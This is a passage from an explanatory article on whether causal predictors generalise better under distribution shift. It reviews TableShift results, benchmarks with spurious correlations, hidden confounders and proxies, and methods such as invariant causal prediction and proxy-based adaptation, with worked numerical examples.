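To check whether they had mislabelled an input, Nastl and Hardt also removed causal inputs one at a time, added others one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Almost none of these selections beat the full set. The exception was a task from an online learning tool, where the predictor estimates whether a student will solve a problem at the first attempt and the environments are schools. Leaving out the skill the problem tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools. Nastl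 and Hardt don't explain this result, but it doesn't favour causal predictors, because the skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study.

### Why extra inputs might do no harm

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for the main result. If two environments contain the same cases in different proportions, and the proportions depend only on the inputs, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. This kind of difference is a form of covariate shift. The explanation seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that most large losses on such tables come from a change in the outcome given the inputs.

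An all-features classifier can lose a lot of accuracy at deployment and still be the best predictor available, because it only has to pick the likelier answer. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain set of inputs have a high income in the training environment, and 60% at deployment. The classifier's accuracy for these people falls by 20 points, but "high income" is still the likelier answer, so no other predictor could do better with the same inputs. But when a predictor outputs a number, as in the earlier examples, any change in the average outcome makes its answer wrong.

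Nastl and Hardt also doubt that causal effects are as universal as the theory assumes. They cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Such a difference is a change in mechanism, and limiting a predictor to causes does not protect it from that.

### Were the causal inputs stable?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), Machlanski, Riley and colleagues re-examine the income, public health insurance and voting tasks, three of those with the largest gaps between causal and all-features predictors. They use Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift, which show how much an input's relationship with the outcome differs between environments. Many of the inputs with the largest shifts were ones Nastl and Hardt had called causal, including place of birth and race on the income task, and age and two kinds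 of disability on the insurance task. Many non-causal inputs hardly shifted, and the all-features predictor could use these while the causal predictor could not.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or some causes were hidden. A third possibility is that the distribution of a measured cause changed. The theory only requires the outcome to be stable given all its causes together, so its relationship with one cause can shift when another changes. In the three-cause example, the average outcome given X1 alone is x1 + 8. If the mean of X3 rises from 2 to 4, this becomes x1 + 14, even though X1 is a true cause and all the causes are measured. So a shift in one input's relationship with the outcome doesn't prove that the input was labelled wrongly.

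Nastl and Hardt write that their results do not contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for tables of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues also say that the assumptions failed, but they fault the study for not checking whether inputs were stable before choosing them. However, checking stability at deployment requires outcomes from the deployment environment, and someone with plenty of those could train a new model on them.

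To show when causal inputs do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r is a list of non-causal inputs with coefficients b, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s is 1. At deployment, s is either 1 again or −1, which reverses the relationship between r and the outcome. They fitted one linear regression to x alone and another to all the inputs. The all-features predictor won when s stayed at 1, and the causal predictor won when s became −1.

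The reversal appears in a simple case where r is a single input, a and b are 1, and x and r are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The all-features predictor learns x + r. At deployment it is wrong by (s − 1)·r plus the noise, so its mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)². The causal predictor learns x, and its mean squared error is 1 + s².

| s at deployment | All-features predictor | Causal predictor |
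|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (no relationship) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The relationship doesn't have to reverse for the causal predictor to win. It only has to fall below half its original strength.

Since r appears in the equation that generates y, it is a cause of y under the usual definition, and changing s changes the mechanism. The experiment therefore also shows that leaving out a cause helps if its effect is going to reverse. Using a true effect of the outcome as a predictor can increase error in the same way. In the earlier hospital example, if a new kit reports the blood marker with its sign reversed, as −Y plus the same measurement error, the predictor that averages the marker with the causes has an error of 97.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

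### Benchmarks that favour ordinary training

Earlier research on images produced similar results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed, a collection of image datasets with several environments each. With careful tuning, ordinary training on the pooled data was more accurate on average than the best specialised methods of the time. *Domain Generalization* (2025) collects later findings of this kind, including a 2025 result in which an improved version of ordinary training beat all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

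The benchmarks may be partly responsible. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) is about spurious correlations, which help a model in training but do not hold everywhere. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a medical example. Researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images, many of which showed the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on such images but may miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not been treated yet.

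A benchmark can reveal this only if the correlation changes between training and testing. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environment are also more accurate at deployment, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The synthetic example shows why this pattern is a warning sign that the correlation may not have changed. Take predictors of the form x + w·r, where w, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the predictor relies on r. The training error is 1 + (1 − w)², which falls as w increases. If s is still 1 at deployment, the deployment error falls too, so the two accuracies rise together. If s becomes −1, the deployment error is 1 + (1 + w)², so increasing w makes the predictor better in training but worse at deployment.

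Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious correlations, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They also audit leading datasets, including some from the DomainBed and WILDS collections, and find that most still show accuracy on the line. They argue that ordinary training does well on such datasets because the datasets do not penalise reliance on spurious correlations.

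Other comparisons of benchmarks fit this account. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes between datasets whose environments contain different kinds of image and datasets in which a correlation changes between environments. It places the widely used PACS and VLCS datasets in the first group. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the test images in one WILDS dataset were taken several years after the training images, which makes them different but does not reverse any correlation a model might have learned. The problem also affects text. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied question-answering models and found that the datasets meant to test them in new conditions often share the spurious shortcuts of the training data. Some of these datasets were worse at revealing reliance on shortcuts than ordinary held-out data.

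A good average can also hide a large and systematic failure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of common benchmarks for groups of similar examples on which the pattern reverses, so that models with higher accuracy in training have lower accuracy at deployment. They found such groups, some of which made up more than half of the test set. Because they looked for these groups on purpose, the result does not indicate how often a user would meet one.

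This criticism has a limit, because keeping only the benchmarks on which ordinary training can fail shows which methods cope with such failures, but not how common the failures are. Nastl and Hardt's tasks came from ordinary differences between regions, schools and groups of patients. Their results are probably the better guide for someone moving an income model from one state to another, but what happens when a correlation no longer holds may matter more to someone installing a medical model where a missed case could be fatal.

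### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a causal predictor needs a non-causal correlation that changes enough between training and deployment. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives theoretical evidence that the correlation has to reverse at deployment or become much weaker relative to the noise. The mechanism also has to stay the same, and the measured causes have to predict the outcome reasonably well. They predicted it poorly in the seven tasks where the causal predictors mostly gave a constant answer.

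Real events can provide such tests, and the 2025 audit recommends looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical cases. In one, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance dropped sharply when the hospital changed its information system in 2008, but it held up well if the researchers had first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts chosen by experts.

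The other case concerns deaths from pneumonia. Researchers wanted a model to identify low-risk patients who could be treated at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. They would not get that treatment at home, so hospitals using the model could have sent home some of the patients at greatest risk. Limiting the model to causes would not fix this, since asthma itself affects the risk of death. The model would also have to take account of the treatment.

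Causal and other specialised methods are more likely to beat ordinary training when researchers plant a strong correlation in the data, though the gains vary a lot. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data and flipped them at deployment. When the correlation was extreme, ordinarily trained models did worse than chance and the specialised methods beat them. The specialised methods still did poorly compared with an ordinary model trained without the planted correlation.

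Colored MNIST is a common test of this type. It contains handwritten digits coloured red or green so that colour helps to predict the label in training. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ordinary training on 500 images reached 69% accuracy after the colours shifted, invariant risk minimisation reached 72%, and a model that saw only grey images reached 82%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%. The advantage of invariant risk minimisation over ordinary training was small, about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

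*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports much larger gains. Its method uses a small amount of unlabelled deployment data to prepare a classifier for a range of plausible shifts. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and by 49.5% on CelebA, where gender is a misleading clue to hair colour. The gain on Colored MNIST was 6.6%. Most of the competing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. These tests can therefore separate good methods from bad ones, but the best-performing method had information about the deployment environment that a purely causal predictor does not use.

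Benchmarks of this kind also need to report any accuracy that models lose when they are made more robust. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two visual question-answering models on examples containing spurious correlations. Training on more kinds of correlation improved their accuracy on kinds they had not seen, but reduced it on images without a spurious correlation. Whether this training raises average accuracy therefore depends on the proportion of each type of image in the test.

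An analyst may be able to collect a few outcomes at deployment and use them to choose which inputs to rely on. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They give two reasons why invariant predictors often do worse than ordinarily trained ones on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually don't contain enough information to identify the invariant inputs, and even when they do, a predictor limited to those inputs may be weak in the deployment environment. Their procedure trains one predictor for each plausible set of inputs, then uses labelled deployment cases to choose between them or combine them. If none of the predictors seems good enough, it uses a model trained only on the deployment cases.

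The number of labelled cases this takes depends on how much the candidates differ. With K candidates and a gap of Δ between the deployment errors of the best one and the others, it is roughly proportional to

log(K) / Δ

provided that there is plenty of training data and the inputs themselves have not shifted too far. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably manage with substantially fewer, even with two candidates and unlimited training data.

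In the hospital example with one blood marker, the errors of the causal and all-features predictors differ by 0.5 if the kit has not changed. If the new kit reads 1.5 units too high, they differ by only 0.06. Finding the better predictor then takes about eight times as many labelled patients as with an unchanged kit, but choosing the wrong one adds very little error. If the kit reads 10 units too high, the difference is 24.5, and a handful of labelled patients may be enough to show that the marker is no longer reliable.

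## What happens when a cause is at work but was never measured?

A causal predictor needs all the direct causes of the outcome, and few datasets contain them all. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) argues that these missing causes help explain results such as Nastl and Hardt's, in which predictors using all the features did best on 16 tasks. Inputs that are not causes can carry information about unmeasured causes. Whether they still do at deployment depends on what has changed, and you can't always tell what has changed from the inputs alone.

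### Why invariance fails

Write C for the measured causes of the outcome and U for the hidden ones. The mechanism determines P(Y | C, U), the distribution of the outcome given both, and suppose that the mechanism never changes. An analyst who sees only C can sort the cases by C but not by U, so a group of cases with the same C contains a mixture of values of U. The outcome's distribution in that group is an average over those values, weighted by how common each one is:

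P_e(Y | C) = ∫ P(Y | C, U) · P_e(U | C) dU

The subscript e marks the parts that can differ between environments. The weights have it and the mechanism doesn't, so the left side can change even though the mechanism stays the same.

Suppose half the patients with a certain test result carry a gene that raises their risk of a disease from 10% to 50%. The average risk for patients with that result is 30%. In a hospital where only a fifth of such patients carry the gene, the average risk is 18%, even though the gene has the same effect.

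The weights can change even if the hidden cause stays equally common. Suppose doctors at one hospital give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and the records show who took the drug but not how sick they were. At a second hospital, doctors give it regardless of severity. The drug works equally well at both hospitals, and the patients are equally sick overall. But those who took the drug recover more often at the second hospital, because they were less sick to begin with.

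Here only the way doctors assign the drug has changed, and the drug is a measured cause. The invariance principle covers such changes when all the causes are measured, but not when severity is unmeasured. Severity is a hidden confounder, which is an unmeasured cause that influences both the measured inputs and the outcome.

### A stand-in for the missing cause

Zuo and Wang work through a small example with one hidden cause, C1, one measured cause, C2, and a proxy, X:

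Y = C1 + C2 + noise
X = C1 − C2 + noise

The causes and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X depends on C1 but has no effect on the outcome. In medicine, X could be a laboratory measurement that reflects a bodily state nobody observes directly.

A predictor that uses only the measured cause outputs C2. Its residual is C1 plus the noise in Y, so its mean squared error is 2.

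The proxy improves on this because X + C2 equals C1 plus the noise in X. Those two parts have the same variance, so the best estimate of C1 is half their sum. The best predictor from both inputs is therefore

C2 + (X + C2)/2 = 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X

Its residual contains half of C1, half of the noise in X, and the noise in Y, so the error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

Suppose that an analyst fits both predictors in this environment and then uses them elsewhere without refitting. The same calculation gives their errors after various changes:

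| Change at deployment | C2 only | C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| C2 varies more | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 2 added to X | 2 | 2 |
| Noise of variance 6 added to X | 2 | 3 |

Although the proxy X is not a cause of the outcome, using it makes the predictor more robust when the hidden cause shifts, which is when it helps most. If the mean of C1 rises by 2, the outcome and X both rise by 2 on average. The predictor that uses X predicts half of that rise, while the causal predictor predicts no change. Using X becomes harmful only when something disturbs X itself, such as a worse measuring device, and the added noise has a variance above 2.

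If the mean of C1 differs between the training environments, invariant causal prediction rejects every subset of the inputs, as in the earlier case of two hospitals with a hidden cause. If the analyst then uses the overall average instead, the error is 3 even when nothing has shifted, while the causal predictor's error is 2.

Dropping a disturbed proxy is a crude remedy because it discards the information that even a noisy X contains about C1. If the added noise has variance v, the best weight on X + C2 is 1/(2 + v), which gives an error of 2 − 1/(2 + v). With v = 6, the error is about 1.88, which is lower than that of either predictor in the last row of the table. Keeping the old weight of one half causes the harm. An analyst could estimate the new weight from outcomes in the new environment, but these are often unavailable.

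### Choosing inputs without seeing outcomes

The algorithm of Zuo and Wang uses the inputs of the new environment, without outcomes, to decide which predictor to apply there. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Pool the data from all training environments and fit one predictor for each candidate subset of the inputs.
2. For each training environment, compute a short summary of its inputs, such as their variances and correlations, and measure the error of each predictor there.
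3. Learn a rule, for example a small decision tree, that takes the summary and picks a predictor. Choose the rule with the smallest average error across the training environments.
4. In a new environment, compute the same summary from its unlabelled inputs and use the predictor that the rule picks.

The rule can also average several predictors instead of picking one. It doesn't need to know which inputs are causes.

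In the example, the variance of X is normally 2 higher than the variance of C2. Noise added to C2 raises both variances equally, and a shift in the mean of C1 changes neither. Noise added to X raises only the variance of X. A good rule would therefore drop X once the gap exceeds 4, which means the added noise has a variance above 2.

Zuo and Wang simulated this with 60 test environments, divided equally between shifts in the mean of C1, noise added to C2 and noise added to X. Their method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it. The advantage disappeared when the training environments had no shifts, because the method had no examples of a proxy becoming unreliable. With very noisy outcomes and only five training environments for each type of shift, the method did worse than always using the proxy, with an average error of 2.80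 against 2.49.

A more flexible method lets every coefficient vary with the summary, so it can lower the weight on a noisy proxy gradually instead of dropping it. In the main simulation its error was 1.81, lower than that of the method that only chooses inputs. But it has more to estimate, so irrelevant inputs can make it less accurate. With five irrelevant inputs, its error rose to 2.35, while the error of the method that only chooses inputs stayed at 2.14. The flexible method also did worse when the training shifts were at most half as strong as the largest ones at deployment, because it then had to extrapolate its coefficients.

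A theorem guarantees that, given enough training environments and enough data from each, the learned rule does about as well as the best rule of its type. The theorem assumes new environments are drawn at random from the same population as the training ones. That assumption may be reasonable for another day in the same city, but it doesn't hold for a new kind of disturbance.

### Bicycle rentals and incomes

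Zuo and Wang also tried the methods on two real datasets. One contains 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They treated each day as an environment and predicted rentals from temperature, "feeling temperature", humidity and wind speed. They trained the predictors on four fifths of the days and tested them on the rest, rotating through five consecutive blocks of days. The other dataset contains 1.66 million census records, with each state as an environment and the logarithm of a person's income as the outcome. These are the mean squared errors:

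| Method | Bicycle rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts every coefficient | 30.37 | 0.6134 |
| Chooses inputs | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Least squares | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not tested |

On the bicycle data, choosing inputs reduced the error of least squares by about 4%, and adapting every coefficient reduced it by about 13%. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the inputs in any of the five rounds, so it predicted the same average for every hour. Anchor regression ended up with γ = 1 each time, so it was nearly the same as least squares.

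The bicycle data show that adapting to unlabelled inputs can help, but they are a less clear test of the theory about proxies. Weather presumably affects whether people cycle, so these inputs are causes, but they may also be proxies for hidden causes. Temperature, for instance, changes with the hour of the day, which must matter a great deal but is not among the inputs. If an input is both a cause and a proxy, adjusting its weight makes more sense than dropping it, which is consistent with the more flexible method's better result.

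Choosing inputs cut the error on income by only 0.4%, much less than the variation between the groups of states used for testing. The census data did show the danger of adapting too freely. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of each state with a fixed list of averages, spreads and proportions, the flexible method's error nearly doubled to 1.18. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The flexible method's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for least squares and 0.89 for the method that only chooses inputs.

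### Two changes that look the same

No summary helps if two different changes have the same effect on the inputs. In the example, suppose that noise of variance 6 is added either to the hidden cause C1 or to the proxy X. In both cases the variance of X rises from 3 to 9. The variance of C2 and its covariance with X stay the same, so the inputs have exactly the same distribution. The errors are very different:

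| Noise added to | C2 only | C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause C1 | 8 | 3 |
| Proxy X | 2 | 3 |

The analyst should keep the proxy if the hidden cause has become more variable, because the proxy is then more useful than before, but drop it if the proxy has become noisier. Zuo and Wang prove that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both cases. The method that adapts every coefficient uses the same information, so it has the same problem. A change in the mean of C1 or X can also cause this problem, because either one changes the average of X.

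Keeping the proxy is the safer choice in this example, because it gives an error of 3 either way, whereas dropping it gives either 2 or 8. Someone who knows that the laboratory has just changed its equipment still has good reason to drop the proxy. A few outcomes from the new environment would also help with the choice, because the causal predictor's squared errors would average 8 in one case and 2 in the other.

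### Assuming where the shift came from

Other methods avoid the ambiguity by assuming that only one kind of change can happen. Proxy-based domain adaptation assumes that environments differ only in the distribution of the hidden cause. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) states this as the latent shift assumption, under which the inputs, the proxy and the outcome have the same distribution in every environment once the hidden cause is given. New laboratory equipment would violate this assumption.

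Under this assumption, the example is easy to correct. The best predictor when C1 has mean μ is (3·C2 + X + μ)/2, and μ is the average of X in the new environment, because C2 averages zero. This correction keeps the error at 1.5 however far the mean of C1 has moved, whereas the uncorrected error is 1.5 + μ²/4.

If new equipment has instead raised every reading of X by δ, the correction makes the predictions worse. They are δ/2 too high without it and δ too high with it, so the correction quadruples the extra error, from δ²/4 to δ².

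The general method looks for a "bridge function" h of the inputs x and the proxy W that satisfies

E[Y | x, e] = E[h(x, W) | x, e]

in every training environment e. In other words, averaging h over the proxy gives the average outcome for cases with inputs x. If the only measured input is C2 and X is the proxy, the function 2·C2 + X works. Given C2, the average of X is μ − C2, so h averages C2 + μ, which is the correct average outcome. At deployment, the analyst averages the same function over the new distribution of the proxy, which requires no outcomes.

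For this to give a unique answer, the proxy normally has to contain enough information to distinguish every value of the hidden cause, which is called completeness. Rahiminasab and colleagues give the example of drones from several manufacturers, where the hidden cause is manufacturing quality and the proxy is an expert's rating. If the expert can't distinguish two levels of quality, completeness fails. They prove that it is still possible to find the right predictor if there are enough training environments with different mixtures of the groups the expert can distinguish. But the differences in quality that matter for the outcome must show up between those groups, and this can't be tested directly.

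*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) starts from the same formula for averaging over a hidden cause. According to Reddy and colleagues, it trains a separate predictor for each value of the hidden cause. It also assumes that every value found at deployment occurred in training.

A method called Generative Invariance makes almost the opposite assumption. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, use it where the inputs shift but the average contribution of the hidden causes to the outcome does not. It fits

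Y = β·X + K·(X − average of X in the environment) + noise

where β is the causal effect of X and K reflects the hidden cause. The training environments make it possible to separate the two coefficients if the averages of the inputs vary in enough directions. At deployment, the method inserts the new average, which it gets from unlabelled inputs.

In the earlier anchor regression example, X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2·H + noise, where H is hidden. Within an environment, half of any deviation of X from its average comes from H on average, so β and K are both 1. When only X shifts, by any amount, Generative Invariance has an error of 3, compared with 5 for the causal predictor. But if H rises by 3, Generative Invariance treats the higher average of X as a shift in X alone. Its error is then 39, nearly as bad as the causal predictor's 41 and about twice the error of least squares.

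When the average of X rises, proxy-based adaptation assumes that the hidden cause has changed and adjusts its predictions accordingly, while Generative Invariance assumes that X itself has changed. The unlabelled data can't show which assumption is right, so an analyst has to know something about how the environments differ before choosing a method.

### The case for environment-specific relationships

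Reddy and colleagues argue more broadly that when a hidden confounder shifts, each environment requires a different relationship between inputs and outcome. They illustrate this with a simulation of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The outcome rises with the input X in every environment, but the mean of a hidden confounder differs between environments, so a linear regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. Invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and a method that minimises error in the worst training environment gave similar results.

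A simple version shows how this happens. Suppose that the hidden cause H has a single value in each environment, and that across environments its values have mean 0 and variance 4. Let

X = H + noise
Y = X − 2·H + noise

with noise of variance 1 in each equation. Within an environment H is constant, so the slope on X is 1. In the pooled data, a high X usually indicates a high H, which lowers the outcome, and the slope is −0.6.

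Knowing the average of X in each environment solves the problem here, because that average equals H. A regression on both X and the environment's average learns Y = X − 2·average, which has the correct slope. Reddy and colleagues did something similar by giving the regression the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of X in each environment. This recovered the upward trend but left large errors. Adding a proxy for the hidden cause reduced them further, and a regression given the hidden cause did best. The correction again depends on why the average of X has changed. If X rises for a reason unrelated to H, the outcome rises too, but the formula predicts a fall.

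The abstract of the 2026 conference version says that Reddy and colleagues prove that "generalization requires learning environment-specific relationships". The proof uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells one about B and is zero when they are independent. With Ŷ for the prediction and E for the environment, the information that a prediction contains about the outcome is

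I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) − I(X; Y | Ŷ) + [I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)]

The first term is the information the inputs contain about the outcome within an environment. The next is the useful information in the inputs that the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues argue that the part in square brackets is zero when a shifting hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome, and either the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. The best strategy would then be to learn as much as possible within each environment and lose as little of that information as possible.

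The bracketed term is not zero in general. The proof relies on two inequalities that together imply it is zero, because one implies that it can't be negative and the other that it can't be positive. Reddy and colleagues derive both inequalities from the paths in the causal graph, but a graph doesn't determine which of two quantities of information is larger.

The simple version of Simpson's paradox is a counterexample to the formula without the part in brackets. If the values of H are normally distributed across environments with variance 1 instead of 4, the slope in the pooled data is exactly zero and X is independent of Y. A prediction based on X alone then contains no information about the outcome, so I(Y; Ŷ) and I(X; Y | Ŷ) are both zero. But X is still informative within each environment, so I(X; Y | E) is positive, and the formula without the part in brackets would equate zero with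 a positive number.

Mutual information is also an incomplete measure of success, because predictions that are always 10 too high have as much mutual information with the outcome as correct ones. The formula for averaging over a hidden cause better supports a more modest conclusion, that the best predictor from the measured inputs generally differs between environments when the hidden cause shifts. Learning the best predictor for a new environment still requires outcomes from that environment, a proxy for the hidden cause, or an assumption about what has changed.

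### Accuracy with different sets of inputs

Reddy and colleagues also tested their account on eight of the TableShift tasks, with the sets of inputs that Nastl and Hardt had drawn up. In *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for the 2026 conference, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues list these average accuracies at deployment, which match the figures in the May 2025 version of the paper:

| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All inputs |
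|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Worst-environment training | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every model did worst with the strictly causal inputs, as the theory of proxies would predict if important causes are missing. But only two of the five models did best with all the inputs. The other three did slightly better with the arguably causal set, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Boosted trees, the most accurate model, did almost equally well with the two larger sets.

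These small differences don't show that the arguably causal set is better. The figures are averages over five random settings of each model, whereas Nastl and Hardt selected the best setting. A model with poorly chosen settings may handle extra inputs badly, even useful ones. For example, adding the remaining inputs reduced the accuracy of worst-environment training from 83.8% to 78.4% in the training environments.

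The table can't show why the additional inputs help, either. Some inputs outside the strictly causal set, such as obesity in the diabetes task, are probably direct causes, and they would improve predictions even if no input acted as a proxy. To isolate the effect of proxies, Reddy and colleagues ran another simulation with a known causal graph. The added inputs depended on the hidden cause but didn't affect the outcome, and each one reduced the error further. Unlike in Zuo and Wang's example, nothing disturbed the proxies themselves.

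### Do the measured shifts show hidden confounding?

Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift in the eight datasets to show that hidden confounding is common in real data. These were shifts in the inputs, the outcome, the inputs given the outcome, and the outcome given the inputs. All four were above zero in every dataset, which they took as a sign of shifting hidden confounders.

A shift in a hidden confounder can change the distribution of the inputs, of the outcome, of the inputs given the outcome, and of the outcome given the inputs, but other shifts can also change all four. Covariate shift alone usually changes the first three. If one state has older residents and age affects illness, then the ages, the rate of illness and the ages of the ill can all differ between states, although the risk at each age is the same. Only a change in the distribution of the outcome given the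 inputs rules out pure covariate shift.

The estimates of that change can't be right. They are between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the eight datasets, but the outcomes are yes-or-no answers, which contain at most 1 bit of information. Knowing the environment can't provide 2 bits about something that contains only 1, and the limit is even lower, about 0.69, in the other common unit. The four measures are also linked by an equation that holds for any variables:

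I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X) = I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y)

For hospital readmission, the published estimates make the left side −1.96 and the right side −0.01.

The problem probably comes from the estimation method. Survey and hospital records mix numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) describes a lack of estimators for such mixtures and proposes one. Reddy and colleagues used a general toolbox for estimating entropy. They report that all their measures differ significantly from zero across ten random samples, but this shows only that the estimator gives consistent answers, which a biased estimator can also do.

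The evidence is better that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs often changes in tables of this kind, because Liu and colleagues found such changes with a different method. It is harder to attribute the changes to a hidden confounder. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) interprets the same kind of change as an intervention on the mechanism that generates the outcome. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, point to unmeasured variables that change how strongly a treatment works. These variables can make the outcome differ between environments even if they don't affect who gets the treatment, in which case they are not confounders.

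Schur, Kühne and colleagues (2026), in *Outstrumental Variable Regression*, consider a hidden confounder whose distribution stays the same across environments while its effect on the outcome changes. They show that this change can help to estimate the causal effect of an observed variable X. Subtracting the average outcome at each value of X in one environment from that in another cancels the constant effect of X and leaves a difference that reflects the confounder. The analyst can then adjust for this difference. This works only if the difference captures the confounder's contribution to the outcome and X still varies among cases with the same difference.

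The way cases enter a dataset can produce similar shifts. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, compare a hidden cause with selection, such as when a hospital records only patients ill enough to be admitted. Suppose a measured variable W affects X. If a hidden cause of X shifts, the distribution of X at each value of W changes, but the distribution of W stays the same. If admission depends on X and the hospital raises its threshold for admission, both distributions change.

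This difference suggests that we can tell a hidden confounder from selection by comparing many environments and noting which variables change together. A hidden confounder should jointly change the variables it affects directly, while selection should also change the variables that cause them. An algorithm based on this idea classified both types correctly in a case study of cell-signalling data. It assumes that changes in the underlying mechanisms are rare and independent of one another, which is plausible for planned laboratory experiments but less so for American states, where one political decision may change taxes, benefits and health care at once.

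Karlsson and Krijthe's test makes a similar assumption. In each environment, it estimates how the measured characteristics affect who gets a treatment, and how those characteristics and the treatment affect the outcome. If there is no hidden confounder and these two mechanisms vary independently, the two sets of estimates should be unrelated across environments. A hidden confounder can make the estimates vary together because it affects both sets.

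If the test finds a relationship, at least one of its assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) makes the same point about an earlier test, whose positive result could mean hidden confounding, dependent mechanisms or both. Such a test could give better evidence about the TableShift tasks than the four measures of shift, but it would need data from many states or hospitals and an argument that their mechanisms vary independently.

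## What should a predictor do when a cause it relied on is no longer measured?

An analyst may measure a cause in training but not at deployment, for example because a road sensor breaks or a hospital drops a question from its intake form. Like the hidden causes discussed above, this cause still affects the outcome, but the analyst can learn from the training data how it does so and how it relates to the other inputs. That is often enough to predict the outcome well without measuring the cause.

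### Averaging over the missing cause

Let f(x1, x2) be the best predictor from two causes, and suppose that X1 is missing at deployment. As with a hidden cause, the best prediction from x2 alone is the average of f over the values of X1 found among cases with the same x2:

E[Y | x2] = ∫ f(x1, x2) · P(x1 | x2) dx1

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) calls this marginalisation. In practice, an analyst can use complete records to learn which values of X1 tend to occur with each x2. For a new case, they draw many values of X1 given its x2, run f on each one with that x2, and average the results.

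Mean imputation, a common shortcut, replaces the missing value with the variable's average. This works if X3 goes missing in the three-cause example, because X3 is independent of the other two causes and the formula is linear in X3.

Without independence, mean imputation can fail badly. Suppose that

Y = X1·X2
X1 = X2 + noise

where X2 and the noise are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of X1 is 0, so mean imputation always predicts 0·x2 = 0. But X1 usually has the same sign as X2, which makes their product positive more often than not. The average of X1 given x2 is x2, so the right prediction is x2². Its mean squared error is 1, compared with 4 for mean imputation. Even ignoring x2 and always predicting the average outcome, which is 1, would give an error of only 3.

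Filling in the average of X1 for cases with the same x2 gives the right prediction in this example because f is linear in X1. If the outcome were X1², this method would predict x2², but the right prediction would be x2² + 1. Averaging the predictions over many possible values of X1 given x2 is right in both cases.

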